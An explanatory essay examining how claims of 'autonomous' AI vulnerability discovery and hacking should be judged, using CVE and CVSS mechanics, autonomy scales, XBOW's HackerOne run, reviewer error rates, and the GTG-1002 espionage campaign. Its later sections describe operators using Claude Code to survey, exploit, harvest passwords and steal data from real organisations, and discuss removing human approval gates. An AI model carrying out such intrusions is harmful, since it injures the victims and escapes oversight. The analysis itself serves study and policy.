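# What counts as autonomous in AI vulnerability discovery and intrusion milestones

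## Bugs, exploits, intrusions and the claims made about them

Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that let someone do what the software's owner did not permit. For decades people did this by reading code, with help from tools such as fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of malformed inputs to a program and watch for crashes. Since 2024, AI companies, academic researchers and security firms have announced a series of firsts in which an AI system found such a flaw or broke into a network with little or no human help, and forecasters have tried to predict the next ones. Whether an announcement counts as a first depends partly on security terms that long predate language models, and partly on newer terms whose meaning is still disputed.

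### From a bug to an intrusion

Kennelbook is an invented program that veterinary practices run on a server so that pet owners can book appointments online. Its programmer set aside 64 characters of memory for the animal's name but forgot to check that the name fits. If an owner accidentally submits a 300-character name, the booking page crashes. This is a bug, because the program does something its programmer did not intend.

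A bug is also a vulnerability if somebody can use it to do something the owner doesn't permit. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system keeps working). Kennelbook's crash meets this definition because any stranger can take the booking page down at will, whereas a misspelt reminder email is only a bug. The definition is fairly broad, and plenty of real vulnerabilities will never give an attacker more than a crash.

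An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce an actual effect. For Kennelbook, the crude exploit is the long name itself, which causes the crash. A more advanced exploit would use the surplus characters, which spill into neighbouring memory. If they overwrite something the program relies on later, a person who understands the memory layout might be able to make the server run commands. Getting from a crash to running commands is often most of the work. Modern operating systems have defences meant to prevent this, and for some vulnerabilities nobody ever manages it.

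An intrusion starts when someone enters a practice's server without permission, and it includes what they do once inside, such as reading the client list or moving on to the accounts machine. A researcher who runs the exploit against her own copy of Kennelbook, on her own laptop, has not committed an intrusion. The *intrusion* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers attempts to gain access, which would make a failed break-in an intrusion. Milestone claims need the narrower sense, which covers only successful break-ins.

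In practice, these steps don't always occur together. An intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a bug, and one who exploits a flaw that the vendor fixed last year doesn't need to discover it. An AI system could therefore find many vulnerabilities without exploiting any of them, or break into a network without finding anything new.

### Zero-days, reports and fixes

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or uses it, so no fix exists. NIST similarly defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. The term describes who knew about the flaw on a given date, not how hard it was to find or how much damage it could do. Kennelbook's flaw is a zero-day when a student stumbles on it. It is no longer one after the vendor issues a fix, even if many practices haven't installed the update.

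Finders who want a flaw fixed usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately, give the vendor time to fix it, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts zero-days, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it (Willis, 2025). If the fix arrives in time, users get 30 days to install it. As a trial, Google also announces within about a week that it has filed a report, giving the vendor, the product and the dates. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, joined the trial.

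AI companies have begun to shorten these periods. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. These periods apply to reports from 1 January 2027; until then the deadline is 90 days. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It labels AI-found flaws as such and says a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each one.

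The process thins out large headline numbers. On a public dashboard Anthropic tracks what its Claude models have found in open-source software, where volunteers or small teams ("maintainers") often look after the code:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Count |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
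| Maintainers received reports | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |
| Findings received CVE records | 230 |

The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that has not yet been sorted. The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but that share includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rows don't form a strict funnel, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without the firms' check and may contain false positives. Anthropic considers patches the more reliable measure, though a slow one. An announcement could lead with any figure in the table, and the largest is about 165 times the smallest.

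### What a CVE entry records

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each entry its own number. Several hundred organisations, often the makers of the affected products, assign these numbers. An entry must identify at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. The CVE Program's rules say that an organisation that cannot decide whether something qualifies should lean towards assigning a number. A CVE number is therefore good evidence that somebody responsible accepted the flaw as real, but weak evidence that the flaw matters. The rules also forbid numbers for flaws planted for teaching or research and discourage them for products that were never public, so an AI system's success on a practice target does not appear in the catalogue.

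Counting CVE numbers can understate or overstate the number of findings. Anthropic notes that maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing an advisory. One Claude finding in the FreeBSD operating system combines two flaws and carries two CVE numbers.

The optional credit line is the part of the record that bears most directly on AI claims. The prose description must not credit anyone, but a separate field may, and the CVE Program's record format offers nine roles for it, including "finder", "reporter", "analyst" (who validates the flaw) and "tool". Suppose the student left an AI agent running overnight and it came upon Kennelbook's missing check. She could enter herself as finder and the agent as tool, or the agent as finder and herself as analyst. The format allows either and has no field for how much each of them did. Under OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, the standard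 credit is "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", which names both a team and its AI agent, though OpenAI may also credit particular people, systems or agents.

Many CVE records credit no one. In *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, Syed (2026) examined all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week window and found credits in 2,294 (46.9%). None of the 570 records from GitHub or the 438 from Microsoft had any. Syed then traced 43 credited records into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's annotated copy of the catalogue, and found that all 43 had lost their credits because the NVD's format has no field for them. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) replied on the same mailing list that most issuers leave the field empty, partly because attempts to fill it in lead to squabbling. A count of AI discoveries based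 on these records will therefore miss an unknown number.

An AI system's findings also pass through people before they reach the CVE catalogue. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers themselves. The trial requires reproducible evidence and human validation, among other conditions. A CVE number assigned this way would confirm that a flaw is real, but not that an AI system could have established this alone.

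### How a severity score comes about

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, CVSS, rates severity from 0 to 10. The bands in current use, as NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists them, are low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above). An assessor answers a fixed set of questions. Can an attacker reach the flaw over a network? Does the attack need unusual conditions, an account on the system, or some action by a user? How badly would it harm confidentiality, integrity and availability? Each answer has a numerical value. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose damage stays within the affected system, the arithmetic is:

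- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × network reach × complexity × privileges × user interaction
- score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a ceiling of 10

C, I and A are the harms to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if high and 0 if absent. Kennelbook gets the worst rating on every access measure because any stranger can reach it over the web without an account or a user's help. The four values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of about 3.9. If a crash is the only possible effect, impact is about 3.6 and the score is 7.5, or high. If an attacker can run commands, all three harms are high, impact rises to about 5.9 and the score is 9.8, or critical. The same missing length check can receive either score, depending on what the assessor believes an attacker could do with it.

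The published CVSS score is usually the base score, which covers only the flaw's innate features. Separate groups of questions cover whether attackers are using the flaw and how exposed a particular organisation is. Only the organisations running the software can answer these, as Rapid7 (2023) explained for version 4.0. NVD warns that CVSS does not measure risk. Its staff also assume the worst where facts are missing, so a vulnerability receives a 10.0 if the software's vendor gives no details.

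### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text. Someone who pastes Kennelbook's code into a chat window and asks for flaws gets back a written answer, which may list the missing check along with several flaws that don't exist. A language-model agent is a model running in a loop. It receives a goal, picks an action such as opening a file or running the program, receives the result as new text, and uses that result to pick its next action.

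The harness is the software around the model that makes the loop possible. It supplies the tools, which in the Big Sleep work on the database engine SQLite included a code browser and a debugger. A harness may also split the task among several copies of the model, or check the output, for instance by submitting the 300-character name to see whether Kennelbook crashes.

Models have found real flaws without a harness. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* recounts how the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's model o3 in May 2025 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, with no tools and no agent loop. The signal-to-noise ratio was roughly 1 to 50. A harness that tests each suspected flaw can discard many false ones before a person sees them, so results with and without a harness are hard to compare.

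### Forecast questions and milestones

A forecast question states an event and a deadline so that a third party can mark a prediction right or wrong. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no, including what evidence counts. A resolver, either one person or a panel, applies those rules. A hypothetical question might ask whether an AI system will autonomously find a serious zero-day in widely used software before 1 January 2028. Its criteria would have to specify whether a person may choose the target, what severity score counts as serious, how many users make a program widely used, and whether a company's own announcement is enough evidence.

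Timing is also a problem, because a flaw found in November may still be secret in January. Anthropic partly addresses this on its dashboard by publishing a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can later check against the full details. However, the commitment dates beside the hashes come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so a careful resolver would use the day it appeared.

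The invented question is a conjunction of several conditions, all of which a single case must meet. Suppose that in one year an AI system, unaided, finds a serious flaw in a toy program. The next year another finds a serious flaw in a popular web server while an expert steers it, and the year after that a third finds a trivial flaw in the same server unaided. Each condition has now been met at least once, but the milestone has not happened because no single case has met them all. That may happen much later. Requiring all the conditions together also lowers the odds. If five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance, their joint chance would be only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real conditions tend to be correlated, since a better model helps with several at once. This raises the joint chance, but it can never exceed the chance of the least likely condition.

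Adding conditions to a claimed first helps the announcer, since each one can rule out an earlier rival. Google Project Zero presented Big Sleep's SQLite finding as the first public example of an AI agent finding a new, "exploitable" memory-safety flaw in widely used real-world software. Without the word "exploitable", Team Atlanta would have a claim to the title, because it had found a less serious flaw in SQLite at a US government competition earlier that year.

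Disagreements about AI milestones in security centre on five conditions: human involvement, model or harness, target, novelty and severity. For example, a company might announce that its AI autonomously hacked Kennelbook, a fictional booking program for veterinary practices. People may still have been involved, since humans may choose the targets even in a largely automated operation, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The success may be due to a model that anyone can rent, or to a harness that specialists spent a year building around it. The target could have been a working practice with up-to-date defences, or a copy of the program on a test machine. The flaw could have been new to everyone, closely related to one already fixed, or an old one that the practice had never patched. Exploiting it could have given the AI command of the server, or only crashed the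 booking page.

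## What "autonomous" means and how it differs from "automated"

A company that announces an autonomous hack of Kennelbook is claiming that nobody intervened while the system was working and that the system decided for itself what to do next. Either claim can be true without the other. A script can run unattended all night without making any decisions, and an agent that decides what to do next may still stop every few minutes to ask for permission.

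### Two scales of autonomy

Roboticists distinguish "automated" from "autonomous", and Mayoral-Vilches (2025) complains in *Cybersecurity AI* that security companies do not. An automated machine carries out steps fixed in advance, like a factory robot repeating the same weld. An autonomous machine observes its surroundings, reasons about uncertainty, and changes its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers did not program it for. Operating in a complicated setting does not by itself make a machine autonomous, because automation can handle complexity that its designers foresaw.

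A script that submits longer and longer entries to every field on Kennelbook's booking page is automated. It may well find the missing length check, but it would submit the same entries on any other website. An agent that reads the page, guesses which field the programmer neglected, and changes its plan after an error message shows some autonomy in Mayoral-Vilches's sense.

He grades systems on six levels, which he adapted partly from the standard scale for self-driving cars. The levels depend largely on which of four tasks the system does by itself: planning, scanning for vulnerabilities, exploiting them, and mitigating them with fixes or other countermeasures.

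| Level | Name | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing; a person does everything by hand | None in practice |
| 1 | Manual tools | Carries out commands; a person makes every decision | Metasploit, a toolkit for running exploits |
| 2 | Assisted by a language model | Plans and suggests; a person carries out every action | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined situations; people handle unusual cases, validation and mitigation | AutoPT, VulnBot |
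| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Does all four tasks in limited settings, under human oversight | CAI, which aims for this level |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does all four tasks in all conditions, with nobody involved | None |

Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest here. His employer, Alias Robotics, competes with companies he criticises and develops CAI, the only system he names at Level 4, though he describes CAI as only semi-autonomous.

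A bigger problem is that the scale combines the range of tasks with the amount of supervision. Level 4 adds only mitigation to the tasks in Level 3. A system that broke into networks without help would therefore stay at Level 3 if it did no mitigation, which intruders have little reason to do. Levels 4 and 5 cover the same four tasks but differ in how much oversight the system needs and how many situations it can handle.

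*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, uses a simpler scale based on human approval. A Level 0 system only makes recommendations, and a Level 1 system assists a human operator. A Level 2 system carries out parts of the work alone but needs approval at critical points. A Level 3 system plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human intervention.

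These levels describe the authority that designers give a system, so the same model can power a Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent. An operator could raise a system from Level 2 to Level 3 by deleting the approval step, without improving its ability to find flaws. The survey's finding that attacking agents are generally more autonomous than defending ones is also about authority, since defending agents often have to wait for a person's approval. It doesn't mean that models are better at attack. Anyone who quotes a level should also name the scale, because Level 3 is the top of this scale and the middle of Mayoral-Vilches's.

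### The argument that review rules out autonomy

Many systems that companies advertise as autonomous have people reviewing their output. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this disqualifies them. His argument has three premises:

1. A fully autonomous system gets from its goal to its result with no person taking part in its decisions.
2. Anyone who can veto a step takes part in the decision about that step, even if the review comes later.
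3. In a reviewed system, a person can veto the output.

Systems whose work a human reviews are therefore semi-autonomous at best. Mayoral-Vilches adds that a required human click breaks the feedback loop in which a system acts, receives the result and acts again, so he rates such systems no higher than Level 3.

The second premise is stronger than it may look, because even a reviewer who has never refused anything affects how people run the system. People can let it attempt riskier things when somebody is there to catch mistakes, and its record then contains no evidence of how it behaves alone. But if any possible veto counts, almost no system is autonomous, since somebody can nearly always cut the power or cancel the account. A trainee surgeon still performs the operation even though a consultant in the room could take over. In places, Mayoral-Vilches writes only of mandatory gates, which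 is a better version of the argument because a system that halts until somebody clicks "approve" needs a person in order to continue, unlike one that merely has an off switch.

The first premise leaves open what the result is. Suppose an agent produces a working exploit against a test copy of Kennelbook, and a person then decides whether to send the vendor a report. If the result is the exploit, the agent reached it alone, and the person's decision came afterwards. If the result is a report in the vendor's inbox, that decision is part of the task. People may therefore agree on everything the system did but disagree about whether it was autonomous, because they count different things as the result.

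Some writers reject the first premise. *Cyber Autonomy* (Ko, 2020) distinguishes autonomy from full automation and calls it a "man-machine symbiosis", in which people supply the strategy and software supplies scale and speed. In this usage, autonomy includes human involvement. Mayoral-Vilches's usage has shifted. A little over three months after his first paper, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) grouped the top two levels under "agency", described them as autonomous operation with "human oversight only", and gave CAI as an example. That description is hard to reconcile with a rule that any veto excludes Level 5, unless the overseers can only watch.

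### XBOW on HackerOne

The best-known test of the argument is XBOW, an AI system from a startup of the same name. It does penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses. In June 2025 the company announced in *The Road to Top 1* that XBOW had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward known as a bug bounty. The company called the system "fully autonomous" and said that it "requires no human input".

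The same announcement describes a fair amount of human work. Staff helped to sort through the rules of the bounty programmes, with a few problems. One programme, for example, removed XBOW because it did not allow automatic scanners. The company built a scoring system to pick out promising targets. Its security team reviewed every finding before submission, which the company says was to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

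Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, described the system similarly in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. A person gives it a web address and perhaps login details, and it then works alone. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, engineers take that as a sign the model needs adjusting. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, called XBOW "autonomous within the scope you set for it". HackerOne later separated companies from individuals on its leaderboards, partly because XBOW had a whole company behind it.

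On Shahriar and colleagues' scale, XBOW was at Level 3 if the task ran from receiving an address to producing an exploit, but at Level 2 if it also included submitting a report. Mayoral-Vilches places XBOW at "Levels 3-4" in one part of his paper, although under his rule about required clicks it would be at most Level 3.

XBOW addresses doubts about reliability mainly with automatic checks it calls validators. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explained why the company does not simply use a model to judge whether each suspected flaw is real. Real flaws are so rare that even an accurate judge would mostly raise false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 suspicions is correct and the judge is right 99% of the time, then among a million suspicions it would flag 99 of the 100 real flaws, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 false ones. Only about 1% of the flagged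 cases would be real.

XBOW instead asks the agent for evidence that ordinary code can check. In one method, the team hides a random string where no outsider should be able to read it. Nobody could guess the string, so an agent that returns it must have gained access. The company says some of its other validators do use a language model.

Mayoral-Vilches dismisses validators as scripted tests that cannot judge unfamiliar cases. Dolan-Gavitt's list of limitations partly supports him. Some programs let users read any file on purpose, which a validator may wrongly report as a flaw. Violations of a program's business rules, such as one customer seeing another's private profile, are hard to check unless a person plants the strings by hand. A model passed a validator's check three times without finding a real flaw. De Moor put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

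These are good reasons to doubt that validators can replace reviewers, but they aren't reasons to call XBOW less autonomous. The agent still chooses its method, and the scripted check at the end of its work involves no human decision.

In August 2025, XBOW's head of security, Waisman, reported in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had reached first place globally for the second quarter and that the company would stop pursuing the leaderboard. Waisman also wrote that XBOW "augments teams" and was not meant to replace human testers.

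### Removing the gate

A human gate is a point at which a system must wait for a person's approval or review. XBOW's defenders can argue that its gate existed because HackerOne required one. Prins's *Welcome, Hackbots*, from February 2025, says that AI-powered tools on the platform must not run fully autonomously "yet", and that human experts must investigate and confirm each potential vulnerability before submission. A gate that exists only to satisfy such a rule reflects what the platform permits, but if the operator needs the gate because the output is unreliable, it is evidence about the system.

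Suppose two firms each run an agent on booking programs like Kennelbook, and staff must approve every report. The first firm's staff read 200 reports and approve 198 without changes. The second firm's staff also read 200, but throw out 150 and rewrite most of the rest. Under Mayoral-Vilches's argument, both agents belong in the same category, even though the first could have worked alone with almost the same results.

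Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, justified its rule partly by saying that AI tools lacked critical thinking and an understanding of context, which is a point about reliability. A few months later, in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins complained of invented vulnerabilities that were hard to tell from real ones, and praised XBOW's validators as a potential solution. The rule was therefore a response to AI tools in general, and XBOW may have needed it less than most.

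If the reviewers keep records, we can test how much the gate matters by calculating how much worse the results would be without it. If they see *n* findings, reject *r* and correct *c* of the others, then (*r* + *c*)/*n* is the share that would have gone out wrong or flawed without them. For the two Kennelbook firms, this share is 1% and well over 75%.

XBOW has not published how many findings its staff rejected, so outsiders cannot apply the test to the most famous case. Of the nearly 1,060 reports that XBOW submitted after staff review, 886 had an outcome when it published its figures. Programmes had accepted 433, or just under half, and 208 were duplicates. The other 245 (28%) were 209 "informative" reports, which called for no fix, and 36 that were not applicable, most of which XBOW's own team had closed. Many of the informative reports described kinds of flaw that the programmes exclude,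 so 28% is not an error rate. The counts still contradict XBOW's statement that programme owners had confirmed every submission as real.

Anthropic's figures are closer to what the test requires. The outside firms on its dashboard rejected 5.8% of the findings they reviewed. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from Anthropic, gives a more detailed breakdown for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Reviewers, nearly all of them from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They rejected 165 (9.4%) as false and accepted another 493 (28%) as real but lowered their severity to medium or below. The share needing human intervention is therefore 9%, or 38% if a wrong severity rating counts as an error, as it would for someone deciding what to fix first.

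Most of Anthropic's reports go straight to maintainers without this check, and its dashboard gives no separate error rate for them. A recent case at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, gives some idea of that rate. The project had enrolled in OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code, and in November 2026 it received an automated email listing 45 security vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three to be no bug at all, and one to be so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the reported flaw.

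The system had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Those standards had recently risen, and Anthropic's analysis had rated all but one of the 45 as low severity, so applying the label "vulnerability" more strictly might have avoided much of the disagreement. Stenberg does not say whether anyone at Anthropic looked at the findings first. If nobody did, the checking was left to curl's maintainers, who did it over several days. An earlier batch of five findings, from Mythos, had fared worse. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

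One weakness of the test is that it relies on reviewers being right, and they miss things. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, largely because many findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. Another is that the consequences of a mistake vary. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in vulnerability reports, where a false report wastes a maintainer's time, but ruinous in an intrusion, where one clumsy step can alert the defenders and end the operation.

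Software now also does some of the reviewing. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne's own AI agents close clear-cut reports such as spam and duplicates. The agents handle close to half of all reports and are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler cases. People still review the complex reports, and any automatically closed report goes back to a person if the researcher comments on it. As software takes over more of the checking, the absence of a human reviewer will be weaker evidence of how reliable the original system was.

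### Three hard cases without language models

People built systems that ran unattended long before language models existed, and any definition of autonomy has to deal with them.

The simplest example is a fuzzer. Someone points one at Kennelbook on a Friday evening and goes home. It submits millions of malformed bookings, and early on Sunday a very long animal name crashes the program. The vendor didn't know about the flaw, so the fuzzer has found a zero-day. It ran unattended all weekend, and no AI agent could do better on that measure.

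It is harder to say whether the fuzzer made choices. The simplest fuzzers only generate random input. Many modern ones keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and vary it further, so Sunday's inputs depend on Saturday's results. This is a form of adaptation, but the designer has fixed the rule for it. When one input fails, a fuzzer tries another, whereas an agent might give up on the name field, read Kennelbook's documentation and start examining how the program handles passwords. The difference is one of degree, and I don't expect everyone to draw the line in the same place. A fuzzer also only finds the crash, and a person normally has to work out whether it is a vulnerability.

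A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, entered Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, then used each infected machine to look for others to infect. Ko notes that it disabled unpatched equipment in British NHS hospitals. Its makers did not approve any of the individual intrusions, so the case that it had no human gate is stronger than the case for XBOW. It also attacked real organisations that had not agreed to a test.

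But a worm of this kind makes hardly any choices. It uses the same exploit everywhere and moves on to another address if the exploit fails. It would not help an attacker who wanted the client list from one particular veterinary practice if that practice had installed the update. An intrusion can therefore run without any human involvement and still be only automated in the roboticist's sense, so the absence of a human veto is not enough for autonomy.

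The machines in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge come closer to having both properties. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in 2016. According to Ko, the systems found vulnerabilities, proved they were real and repaired them in real time without human intervention, while also attacking one another. None used a language model. Leading entries combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program as a set of equations and solves them for the inputs that reach a given point.

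These machines had to decide, for example, whether to install a repair that might slow down their own service. Ko contrasts such systems with security "playbooks", which trigger a scripted response to a particular event. Still, the machines chose among techniques that their designers had built in, and they worked on software written for the contest. They could not have read Kennelbook's manual or tested a kind of program that their designers had not prepared for.

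The 2016 contest is hard to place on Mayoral-Vilches's scale. Its machines did all four of the scale's tasks (planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating) without human control, nine years before he published it. His Level 5 excludes them because they could not handle all conditions, but his Level 4 assumes human oversight that they didn't have. The contest also makes it risky to announce the first "autonomous" discovery of a vulnerability without saying what is new about it. Language-model agents can work on a far wider range of programs than the 2016 machines and can change their approach in ways that nobody listed beforehand. That is a real advance in adaptive choice, but operation without human control is much older.

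### Five decisions a person may keep

A claim of autonomy is easier to judge when it specifies which decisions people kept. There are five that they can keep or hand over separately. XBOW's period on HackerOne shows how mixed the answer can be:

| Decision | What it settles | Who made it for XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What would count as success | Staff |
| Target | Which program or organisation to work on | Staff set the limits, and software ranked the sites |
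| Method | Which steps to take | The agent, using tools that staff had built |
| Approval | Whether a step may go ahead | Staff, before each report |
| Checking of results | Whether a finding is correct | Validators, then staff, then the organisations that received the reports |

Approval and checking are easy to confuse because the same person often does both at once, but either can happen without the other. A reviewer may be certain that a flaw in Kennelbook is real and still refuse to let the agent exploit it on a working practice's server. Another may approve a report that nobody has verified. Removing an approval step might make the system far more dangerous without changing the quality of its findings, whereas removing a check mainly lets errors through.

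The gate-removal test also works for the other decisions. The company could measure how much XBOW's results depended on people choosing its targets by letting the system choose its own, within the law, and comparing what it found with what it found on human-chosen targets for the same budget. It could measure how much the method depended on people by counting how often engineers had to adjust the model.

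The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign chose the targets and kept some approvals for themselves, but left much of the method to the AI. OpenAI uses the phrase "without human intervention" in one of its capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A reader could apply that phrase to any of the last four decisions, but hardly to the goal. People chose the goal in every case here, including the worm, so a definition that also required the system to choose its own goal would exclude them all.

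## How much of the work the AI did

A list of the decisions people kept doesn't show how much of the work they did. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the operators made only a few decisions about each target, and Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. That figure, which became the best-known claim about the campaign, depends on what counts as work. Other reasonable ways of counting put the AI's share anywhere from zero to more than 99%.

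### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it said the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

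The operators had built a harness that split each operation into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude, which mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. After an operator entered a target, the AI surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, it collected passwords, moved on to other machines, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In a later Anthropic analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) add that the AI changed its approach when it met systems nobody had anticipated. If so, the campaign was autonomous in the roboticist's sense, not just automated.

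People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter web post with the same title as its report, Anthropic put the number of critical decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign. Guru and colleagues say a person also directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' own machine, and they think this suggests that the operator kept the most important decisions.

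Anthropic's full report says the AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion, but its web post says the AI did 80 to 90% of "the campaign". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes the difference but could not determine whether it was only a rewording. The difference matters because a campaign also includes planning, choosing targets and building the harness, and people did much of that. The full report's version is therefore safer to quote. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the campaign's tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity, but it has not published a formula.

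Another number in the web post was wrong. Anthropic first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". By then the mistake had spread. In *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, a commentary for SC Media, the security entrepreneur Mike Bell repeated it and asked how the attackers could have paid for so much use.

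### Counting time

The full report compares the AI's working time with the operators' in two examples. One starts with the search for a vulnerability and ends inside the target's network, and the other covers the theft of a database. The AI's share of the time is its time divided by the total.

| Example | AI time | Human time | AI's lowest share | AI's highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 60/70 = 86% | 240/242 = 99% |
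| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 120/140 = 86% | 360/365 = 99% |

The lowest share combines the AI's shortest time with the operator's longest, and the highest share does the opposite. But long jobs probably take longer to review, so pairing the two shortest times and the two longest times gives a narrower range of 95 to 97%. This is higher than Anthropic's 80 to 90%, so either the company was not counting hours or people did more work outside these two examples.

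Time is a good measure of how many jobs one operator can supervise. Someone who spends ten minutes on a job that keeps the AI busy for an hour could in principle supervise six such jobs at once. But time is a flawed measure of the AI's contribution, because a faster AI gets a smaller share. If a new model did the same job in six minutes and the operator still needed ten, the AI's share of the total time would fall from 86% to 38%, even though it had done the same work.

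Both examples also begin after the harness has been built. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the harness was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Nobody has published how long that took.

The AI's share of the work could depend heavily on how the time spent building its harness is counted. In an invented example, the AI works for 100 hours on a campaign and the operators work for five, so the AI's share is 95%. Counting 200 hours that people spent building the harness lowers the share to 33%. If the group uses the same harness for ten campaigns of that size, the share over all ten is 80%. An outsider who doesn't know the building time or the number of campaigns can't tell which figure applies.

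Anthropic also says it can see only what happened on Claude. Its records would not show an operator trying something by hand, using another company's model, or discussing targets in a meeting. Because the records leave out what people did elsewhere, estimates based on them probably overstate the AI's share of the work.

### Counting actions and decisions

Another approach is to count each party's actions, regardless of how long they took. If Claude made 5,000 requests in a campaign and the operators made six decisions, the AI's share of the actions would be 99.9%. Investigators can often count actions because computers log them. In a later case, a single attacker used Claude Code and an OpenAI model against nine Mexican government agencies. TechRadar reported that the security firm Gambit found AI had generated and executed roughly 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' machines.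 That 75% and Anthropic's 80 to 90% are not on the same scale, so we can't use them to tell which campaign was more autonomous.

Counting actions is a flawed measure because actions are not equally important, and their number depends on how the software divides up the work. Choosing a government ministry as the target counts no more than opening a single web page. An agent that checks 500 pages performs 500 actions if it checks them one at a time, but only one if it checks them all with a single command.

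Counting only approvals of major steps gives the opposite answer. Each of Anthropic's two examples contains one approval, which a person gave, so the AI's share is zero. This is nearly true by definition, because a step that the AI could approve for itself would not be a human gate. The count is useful for deciding who was responsible and who could have stopped the operation. It is a poor measure of ability, since removing the gates would raise the AI's share from zero to 100% without making the AI any more capable.

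Approvals also leave out smaller decisions, such as which system to examine next, and Claude made most of those. Whether an approval involved any real judgement may depend on how long the operator spent on it. Ten minutes might be enough to read a summary of four hours' work and spot a bad idea, but two minutes might only be enough to approve it without checking. Applying the gate-removal test would require knowing how often the operators rejected a proposal or sent the AI back to redo work, and Anthropic has not published this.

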